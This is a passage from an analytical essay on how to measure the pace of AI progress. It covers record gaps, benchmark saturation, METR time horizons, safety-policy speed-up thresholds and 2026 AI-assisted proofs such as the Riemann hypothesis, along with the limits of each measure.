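| Doubles in year 2, triples in year 3, and so on | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

The gaps between records shrink only in the last row. If the gaps on a real test keep shrinking, either the attempts are getting better or their number is growing at an ever faster rate.

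### Records in nine sets of data

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) compared this baseline with more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. Their nine datasets include the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, Formula 1 lap speeds and data-science competitions. The AI dataset covers 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms, about 27 per task.

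In all nine tasks, records accumulated faster than chance predicts, but more slowly than if every attempt were equally likely to set one. Records also came in bursts. Most attempts fell within a few long stretches without a record, and the longer a stretch had lasted, the longer it was likely to continue.

Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution has many components, each with its own score. An innovator can either replace every component at random or refine the best existing solution by changing one component. Once a refinement succeeds, the search moves to another component, which may be easy to improve. One record can therefore lead to several more before progress stalls.

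The model predicts that the number of records grows roughly in proportion to n / ln n, where n is the number of attempts. Increasing attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 would therefore multiply the number of records by about 7.5. The number would rise by only about 30% through chance alone, and tenfold if every attempt were equally likely to set a record.

The model also gives the probability of a long wait. If a task has had n attempts, the last q of them without a record, the chance of waiting at least w more is approximately

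1 / (1 + w/n) × 1 / (1 + w/q)

For a task with 1,000 attempts, if the last record was 10 attempts ago, the chance of waiting at least 10 more is about 50%. If it was 200 attempts ago, the chance is about 94%. A run of quick records is a reason to expect another one soon, but it is poor evidence of a lasting acceleration, because a process that never changes can produce both bursts of records and long gaps.

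Yin and Wang measure the waits between records in attempts. Converting them to years makes a large difference when attempts become more frequent. Suppose the total number of attempts doubles every year. Under their model, the year in which the total rises from 2,000 to 4,000 brings about 1.85 times as many records as the year before. The gaps in years nearly halve, although each attempt is slightly less likely to set a record. So even when people build on each other's work, shrinking gaps may mean only that more people are trying.

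The gaps between records can also change when people start or stop sharing their work. Some contests in a programming series let entrants see the best solution from the start, while others hid it for the first two days. The open periods produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones. In closed data-science competitions, the current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Yin and Wang expect similar effects in AI, where only some companies release their models for others to build on.

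The AI data come from a website that tracked published results. Researchers are more likely to publish an algorithm that beats the record, so the data probably omit many failed attempts and overstate how often an attempt set a record.

Yin and Wang also don't measure the size of advances. In their model, small refinements produce most of the records. Researchers interested in breakthroughs could therefore set a minimum size in advance, such as removing a tenth of the remaining errors. In the example of the five programs, the step from 40 to 52 would qualify, but the step from 52 to 53 would not.

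### How long benchmarks last

A simpler metric is the time from a benchmark's release to its saturation. The table uses a high score as a rough sign of saturation.

| Benchmark | Released | High score | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | About 5 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Over 90%, by early 2025 | At most about 4½ years |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 87.7%, December 2024 | About 13 months |
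| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 91.25%, by December 2026 | At most about 21 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | About 6 months |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. When MMLU came out, the best model scored about 44%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) notes that the answer key has errors for 6.5% of the questions, so even a perfect model might score only about 94%. GPQA consists of doctoral-level science questions. The best model initially scored 39%, while experts scored 65%.

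François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests aim to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Leading models scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 at its release. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24.03% and that four teams passed 85% a year later. The winning systems can run offline, so larger commercial models may have passed 85% earlier.

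ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in a series of games without telling it the rules or the goal. The table's result is for GPT-6 Astra, and it depends heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. That score is short of saturation, but the same model scored 99.9% on the same day when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps.

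### Why the times can shrink without faster progress

The times in the table fall from five years to six months, though not steadily. The five benchmarks are famous ones picked by hand. Including only saturated benchmarks also biases the recent times downward, because a test released in March 2026 could appear in a table made that December only if it was saturated within nine months.

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose researchers release ten tests at the start of every year, and models solve one test from each set after one year, another after two years, and so on up to ten. At the start of 2027, someone averages the solution times of the tests solved so far.

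| Year of release | Tests solved by 2027 | Average time to solve them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 10 | 5.5 years |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 years |
| 2025 | 2 | 1.5 years |

The average falls by nearly three-quarters even though nothing has changed. A fairer method is to take every test from a given year, including unsolved ones, and calculate the share that models solved within two years. In the example, that share is 20% for every year.

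How long a benchmark lasts also depends on how hard its designers make it. Suppose the best model improves by ten points a year on some common scale of difficulty. A test that requires 50 more points than the model has will last five years, and one that requires 20 more will last two. If designers start aiming just beyond current models, tests will be solved sooner even if progress doesn't speed up. Models began at 44% on MMLU and under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, so starting scores aren't evidence that this explains the difference between the two tests. But percentages on different tests aren't comparable, so the scores can't rule it out.

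Developers can also train for a test once they know what it looks like. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC puzzles. Training the model and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1, which the method was built for, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2, the next version. A high score on one ARC test therefore need not indicate a broad ability to reason.

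Leaked answers can also inflate benchmark results. SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs in public software. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which models had to name the faulty file from a description of the problem alone. The models succeeded far more often for software in the benchmark than for other software, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. Leaked solutions and weak checks may have inflated the share of bugs that models appeared to fix several-fold.

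A rising score is better evidence of rapid progress when the questions are new than when the test has been public for years. Developers can't train on new questions in advance, although they can still train for the style of problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems each year, and Google DeepMind's systems went from 28 points out of 42 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. The 2024 systems needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and then took days to solve them. The 2025 system read the original wording and finished within the time limit for human contestants.

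### Time to cross the human range

Another way to stop test makers from influencing the result is to time how long AI takes to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, has done this for several games and image recognition.

| Field | Start | End | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any person | About 50 years |
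| Draughts | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any person | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet image recognition | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The start and end points come from human performance, so nobody can set them just above the level of current models. But they differ between fields. The StarCraft range stops at a high professional level, and the ImageNet figure covers only the range between an untrained and a trained person. A narrow range takes less time to cross than one from beginner to world champion.

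The time before AI reaches the human range is also informative. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image recognition took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only three to match a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time from the first attempt to beginner level at 19 years or less, followed by more than 30 years to pass the best players. A forecaster relying on ImageNet alone would therefore expect a beginner-level AI to become an expert much sooner than one relying on Go, who would expect to wait decades.

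Margondai and colleagues find that more recent systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or beating experts in one to two years, for example on GPQA. These times aren't directly comparable with those for chess and Go, because "well below expert" can be far above a beginner. They are also biased towards quick cases, since a crossing that began in 2024 can be complete by now only if it took less than three years. Still, progress in these areas has been very fast. In chess, any two-year crossing would have had to start from a program that was already strong.

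### METR's time horizon

When a harder test replaces a saturated one, scores on the two aren't comparable, so they can't form a single trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, so a ten-second task and an eight-hour one are on the same scale.

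METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.

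For example, a model might have an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 50% chance on two-hour tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, the model would have a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, but a user who needs an 80% success rate could rely on it only for tasks of half an hour or less.

The time horizon measures task length, not the time between breakthroughs or how long a model can keep working. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person does. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task.

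The pace of progress can be measured by how long the horizon takes to double. Unlike a new record, a doubling is always the same relative size. In March 2025, METR put the horizon of the best models at about an hour and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

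The horizon grew from one hour to 27 in the 20 months between the reports. That is about 4.8 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months. At the older pace, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours. The tasks changed between the reports, so the calculation is approximate, but the shorter doubling time is strong evidence of acceleration on this kind of work.

It is less clear that AI progress has sped up in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both areas, and both suit reinforcement learning because software can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

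The horizon is also much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that its human times are for people new to a project, who would be slower than colleagues who know it well.

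OpenAI's figures are better evidence for the rapid growth of the horizon than for its level. In March 2026, its agents completed 23% of the tasks that take two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of those that take four to eight hours. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the horizon on this work more than doubled in seven months. Naam counters that the length of tasks the agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied.

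METR's measurements have become less certain as models have improved. Its January 2026 update had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the plausible time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on those tasks.

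Errors in the human times can also inflate the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting them could cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. About 15% of the tasks were public, and excluding them reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Leaked answers could cause such a drop, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises that concern about METR's tasks, but METR thought the high scores behind this drop were legitimate.

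Work that requires judgement is even harder to measure, because no program can check the answer. METR's November report includes some such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon can't easily include these results, because it requires a clear distinction between success and failure.

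Longer tasks with checkable answers would extend the scale, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and probably cost more than a million dollars, not including task design. If the time horizon of the best public models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 32 in about a month.

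## The pace of AI-made scientific discoveries as a measure

Good tests for the strongest models have become expensive to write, but science already has plenty of hard, unsolved problems. Their answers can't leak into training data, and there are always harder ones to move on to. If AI became as good at research as people, discoveries should come faster, so the pace of discovery might show how much AI has progressed.

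Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a test of this kind in late 2024. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (2024), he would feel that superintelligence had arrived if the world's scientific progress sped up threefold, or perhaps tenfold. Over five years, a threefold speedup would bring 15 years' worth of discoveries at the old pace, while a tenfold speedup would bring 50.

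Altman was talking about superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, rather than general AI. A system could match people at every intellectual task yet hardly change the pace of science, for example if running it cost as much as hiring a scientist. A narrow system can also speed up a single science. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, credits AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with transforming molecular biology within months.

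### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies apply the same idea to AI research in their safety policies. If AI speeds up that research enough, the company has to strengthen its safeguards, since defences may not keep up with the dangers of newer models. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording at three companies:

- Anthropic's threshold, in a version from April 2026, is double the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling.
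- OpenAI's, from April 2025, is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.
- Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, is progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, with no figure.

Anthropic counts the pace as doubled when one year brings two years' progress. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace, because twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

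The doubled and fivefold thresholds require the same amount of extra progress. A year at double the usual pace produces 24 months' progress and three months at five times the usual pace produce 15 months' progress, so both add 12 months' progress beyond the usual amount.

### The speed-up factor and its baseline

All these proposals rely on a speed-up factor:

speed-up factor = pace of progress with AI / pace of progress without AI

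Altman's test requires a factor of three to ten, OpenAI's threshold is five, and Anthropic's is two. Anterola and colleagues calculate a factor for Anthropic's models using an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The score of Anthropic's best model rose from 145 to 161 between November 2025 and April 2026, a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year from early 2024 to early 2025. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a factor of about 2.7, well short of the five they propose as a common threshold.

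The calculated speedup is above Anthropic's figure of two, but that doesn't show that Anthropic crossed its own threshold. The calculation compares one period with an earlier one, while Anthropic's policy compares actual progress with what would have happened without AI. If bigger computers and more staff would have raised the pace to 30 points a year anyway, AI sped up progress by a factor of only 43.6 / 30, or about 1.5.

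Once researchers use AI every day, nobody can observe how fast they would make discoveries without it, so that pace is hard to estimate. Evaluators can observe an earlier pace and use it as the baseline instead, but they have to keep that baseline fixed. If the pace doubles every year, comparing each year with the one before always gives a factor of two, while comparing with the original pace gives a factor of eight after three years.

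The baseline is even less certain for discoveries, because major ones are rare. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the next 26 years. AI then helped to solve two within three months in 2026. Two in a year is 52 times the earlier rate, but one success in 26 years could easily come from a true rate anywhere from one every five years to one every thousand. The speed-up factor could therefore be as low as ten or as high as 2,000. It also covers only seven mathematics problems, while Altman meant science as a whole.

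A baseline for a single problem is no easier to find. According to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), Alessandro Maria Masullo has worked for nearly 12 years, without AI, on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the two problems solved in 2026. Masullo's former doctoral adviser considers the draft credible, though it is more than 900 pages long and far from ready. AI brought the proof forward by two years if Masullo would have finished in 2028, but perhaps by decades if his draft has a fatal gap.

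### Four mathematical results

Four results from the autumn of 2026 can be used to try out the measure. All four have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which was enough to settle the prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic later used AI to prove the stronger result that a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

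Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the prize problem requires proving that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically sound and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"). An OpenAI model proved the first part but not the mass gap.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude.

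| Result | Found | Formal proof finished | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a force | 5 September | 6 September | 8 September |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | 9 September | 16 October | 26 October |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force | By 20 November | By 20 November | 20 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | 15 November | By 20 November | 20 November |

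The Yang–Mills dates come from a press release quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the Riemann proof late on 15 November. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), the last entry in his own timeline is dated 16 November and is for a more general version of the hypothesis.

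### What the gaps show

The first three announcements are 48 and 25 days apart, so the gap roughly halved. If it kept halving, the next gaps would be about 12, 6 and 3 days, and so on. These gaps would add up to 25 days, so infinitely many breakthroughs would arrive by 15 December 2026.

This conclusion isn't credible, both because infinity is absurd and because two gaps can't show a trend. If OpenAI had announced the Yang–Mills result on a random day between 8 September and 20 November, the last gap would have been 25 days or less about a third of the time (25/73), even without any acceleration.

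The pattern also depends on which results count and how someone dates them:

| Series | Gaps in days | If the pattern continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcements, without Riemann | 48, 25 | Infinitely many by 15 December |
| Announcements, with Riemann | 48, 25, 0 | The series already ended on 20 November |
| Announcements, without Yang–Mills | 73, 0 | The series already ended on 20 November |
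| Discoveries, without unforced blowup | 4, 67 | Gaps grow and the series never ends |

Tao (2026) reported both November results in one post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day they came out. The gap between them is therefore zero, which makes sense for announcements but not for a theory of accelerating discovery. The results also aren't independent events, because Alpöge worked on both.

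Dating the results by discovery reverses the trend, because OpenAI's model had its Yang–Mills proof four days after the forced blowup and the company waited for the formal version before announcing it. Including the unforced blowup doesn't restore the trend, because wherever its discovery falls between then and 20 November, at least one later gap is longer than a month.

Yang–Mills could reasonably be left out, since the mass gap is still open. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a later post on the same blog, argues that the official problem statement excludes this type of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, such as the mass gap. The outside physicists whom OpenAI convened judged that the model had solved the first half of the problem. The dispute is over what the theorem counts towards, not whether the proof is right. A rule that counted only complete solutions of prize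 problems would exclude Yang–Mills and probably count the two Navier–Stokes results as one, leaving Navier–Stokes and Riemann, with a single gap of 73 days.

Adding results is just as easy. OpenAI announced the disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry on 20 May and a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October. With both included, the gaps between announcements are 111, 28, 20, 25 and 0 days, which no longer look like steady halving. OpenAI also released hundreds of results at once in the autumn. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the number at 706, while Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, gives more than 350. If each one counts as a breakthrough, hundreds of the gaps are zero, and the exact number depends on which source is used.

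Companies also choose when to announce results. Anthropic held its stock market launch on 19 November, and Alpöge had asked its chief executive whether he could announce the Riemann proof around then. OpenAI began work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that a rival had solved two prize problems. Competition for attention probably explains some of the clustering. This doesn't make the mathematics less impressive, but it is a good reason not to infer the rate of AI progress from the number of days between press releases.

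### Calendar time and effort

OpenAI reports that the forced blowup took 88 hours and that the group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent, or about 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The true figures are probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through.

The comparison depends heavily on the unit, calendar time or effort. If an average of five mathematicians had worked full time on the problem during the 90 or so years it was open, they would have spent about 450 working years on it. That is about the same effort as the agents spent, though the agents would have been about 9,000 times as fast in calendar time. The number of mathematicians is invented, and an agent-hour isn't really equivalent to a person's hour, but the two measures would differ greatly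 under most assumptions.

The 100 agent-years also can't be credited with the whole solution, because the agents started from what people had already learned. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked out that a force might be used to break the equations. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year on this approach with AI models, and on 15 August they proved a blowup for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction.

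A company can shorten the calendar time a discovery takes by running more agents. During the same project, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents took about 50 hours to prove a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, which is around 5,000 agent-hours, or just over half an agent-year. The Navier–Stokes proof took less than twice as much calendar time but up to 176 times as many agent-hours.

The gaps between breakthroughs could be corrected for computing power, as person-years correct them for population. Multiplying each gap by the computing power in use gives the amount of computing each breakthrough took. If that amount stays the same while the gaps shrink, the AI hasn't become any better at discovery.

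Cost is another possible measure of effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars". The company's agents produced about 300 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, across all the problems they tried. Willison calculates that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The agents used much of the rest on problems they hadn't solved, and a fair price per discovery has to include those failures.

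If chips became cheaper, the cost of an AI-made discovery would fall even if the AI needed just as much computing power to make it. Measuring computing power avoids this problem, but neither measure includes the cost of training the model, which a company can spread over many discoveries.

Calendar time is the measure to use for predicting when the next result will arrive. The computing power used per discovery is better for judging whether AI itself is improving, but it requires comparable figures for several discoveries of similar difficulty. The effort behind the Riemann proof is described as several months of work that produced more than 250,000 pages, rather than as an amount of computing. Cost is the best indicator of how many people could do the same. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes Buckmaster's view that the important thing was not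 the theorems but that one mathematician and a language model could now do all this work in a month.

### Mathematics and medicine

Computers can check a formal proof within hours or days. OpenAI took 17 hours to translate its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of code, yet the Lean community certified it a day after its release.

People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem, and understanding the proof can take much longer. The Yang–Mills committee accepted that result on 10 November, 62 days after OpenAI's model found the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee doesn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version written in ordinary mathematical language. Tao ranks the November results by how "digested" they are and puts the Riemann proof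 last. Dating each discovery by when mathematicians understood the proof would give later dates than any in the table.

However quickly AI finds a drug, testing it takes years because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had given rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

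The effect on the speed-up factor can be worked out. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes two years to find and eight to test, so finding it takes 20% of the total time (p = 0.2). If AI finds it ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 8.2, a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Even if finding the drug took no time, the speed-up would be 1.25 times. To make the whole process ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of it.

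That formula gives the time per drug, not the number of drugs per year. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all at once, approvals could eventually rise tenfold even though each drug still took years. The number of patients and trial sites would limit this. But even if AI had already made drug discovery much faster, the number of approved drugs would not reflect it for several years.

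In other sciences, the delay can be far longer. In the introduction to the interview *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the Sun made less accurate predictions than the older Earth-centred theory. A count of confirmed breakthroughs at the time would have missed it. Such a count can also include a celebrated result that later turns out to be wrong.

Fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence about the pace of science as a whole, and weaker still about general AI. Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, replies that the same methods should work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI's ability to build AI. If he is right, the speed-up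 would spread first to fields where results can be checked quickly, while medicine would still have to wait for clinical trials.

### Changes of theory and the 1905 test

Counting solved problems may also miss the most important kind of discovery. Darwin and Einstein changed how people understood the evidence, rather than answering questions that others had already stated precisely, and many of the best questions came afterwards. Jeannot worries that AI could produce a flood of results within existing theories while changes of theory become rarer. If that happened, a count of solved problems would show science accelerating.

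Jeannot proposes testing whether an AI given all the scientific data available up to 1905 can discover special relativity, Einstein's theory of space and time. The test rests on the argument that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas Einstein had to abandon ideas that physicists took for granted. In June 2026, Jeannot thought the evidence gave little reason to be confident that AI could do it.

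The test would be hard to run fairly. If a model is trained on modern text, the answer is already in its training data, and telling the model to ignore it doesn't solve the problem. Researchers would have to train a new model only on older writing, after removing modern introductions and notes that mention later physics. Far less text survives from before 1905 than companies use to train current models, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak.

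The cut-off date also matters. By 1904, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already published equations central to special relativity, though he interpreted them differently. A model given Lorentz's work would have less left to discover than one given only the physics of 1890. The wording of the question could also give away part of the answer, for example by asking whether time passes at the same rate for everyone.

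Human performance is an awkward baseline. Thousands of physicists had access to the same evidence as Einstein, and almost none of them produced his theory. A model that failed would have done no worse than nearly every physicist of the time. Success would be very strong evidence of an ability to change theories, but one success wouldn't show how quickly a model makes discoveries. To measure that pace, researchers would need to repeat the test with several theories and cut-off dates, and record how much computing each rediscovery took.

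The main reply to Jeannot's objection is that the problems AI solved in 2026 were major. In March, Tao told Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who never expected to see even October's weaker result proved in his lifetime and called the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

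Yudkowsky notes that one could reasonably have asked whether AI's earlier successes were just the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This worry about selection effects applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people had most often named, long in advance, as a warning sign.

The proof also came much sooner than expected. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and according to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected one in 2035 a week before the announcement. In August, after Claude made progress on a related question, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than before. These forecasts show how badly people misjudged the pace of AI, but they can't serve as a baseline for progress without AI, because many were already based on the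 assumption that AI would help.

This evidence counts against a simple version of Jeannot's argument. If language models can only recombine ideas, recombination can evidently achieve much more than most experts expected. It is less clear whether the proof involved a change of theory. Alpöge says it descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, extended with new ideas, some of them Claude's. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work in several areas. This combination could be the new connection he had expected, but mathematicians will have to read much more of the proof to tell whether it contains new mathematics of lasting importance.

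The Riemann hypothesis also came with an exact statement, which Einstein didn't have. The physicist Vishnu Jejjala makes a similar point about Yang–Mills in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. For Yang–Mills, the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check every line, whereas physicists seeking a quantum theory of gravity must first choose the right principles. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, thinks ten mathematicians as good as Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the strategy in the 1980s, would have finished the job by the 1990s, which would make it an achievement of effort more than of new theory.

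A count of discoveries could record changes of theory separately, but historians would have to judge which ones lasted, and that can take decades.
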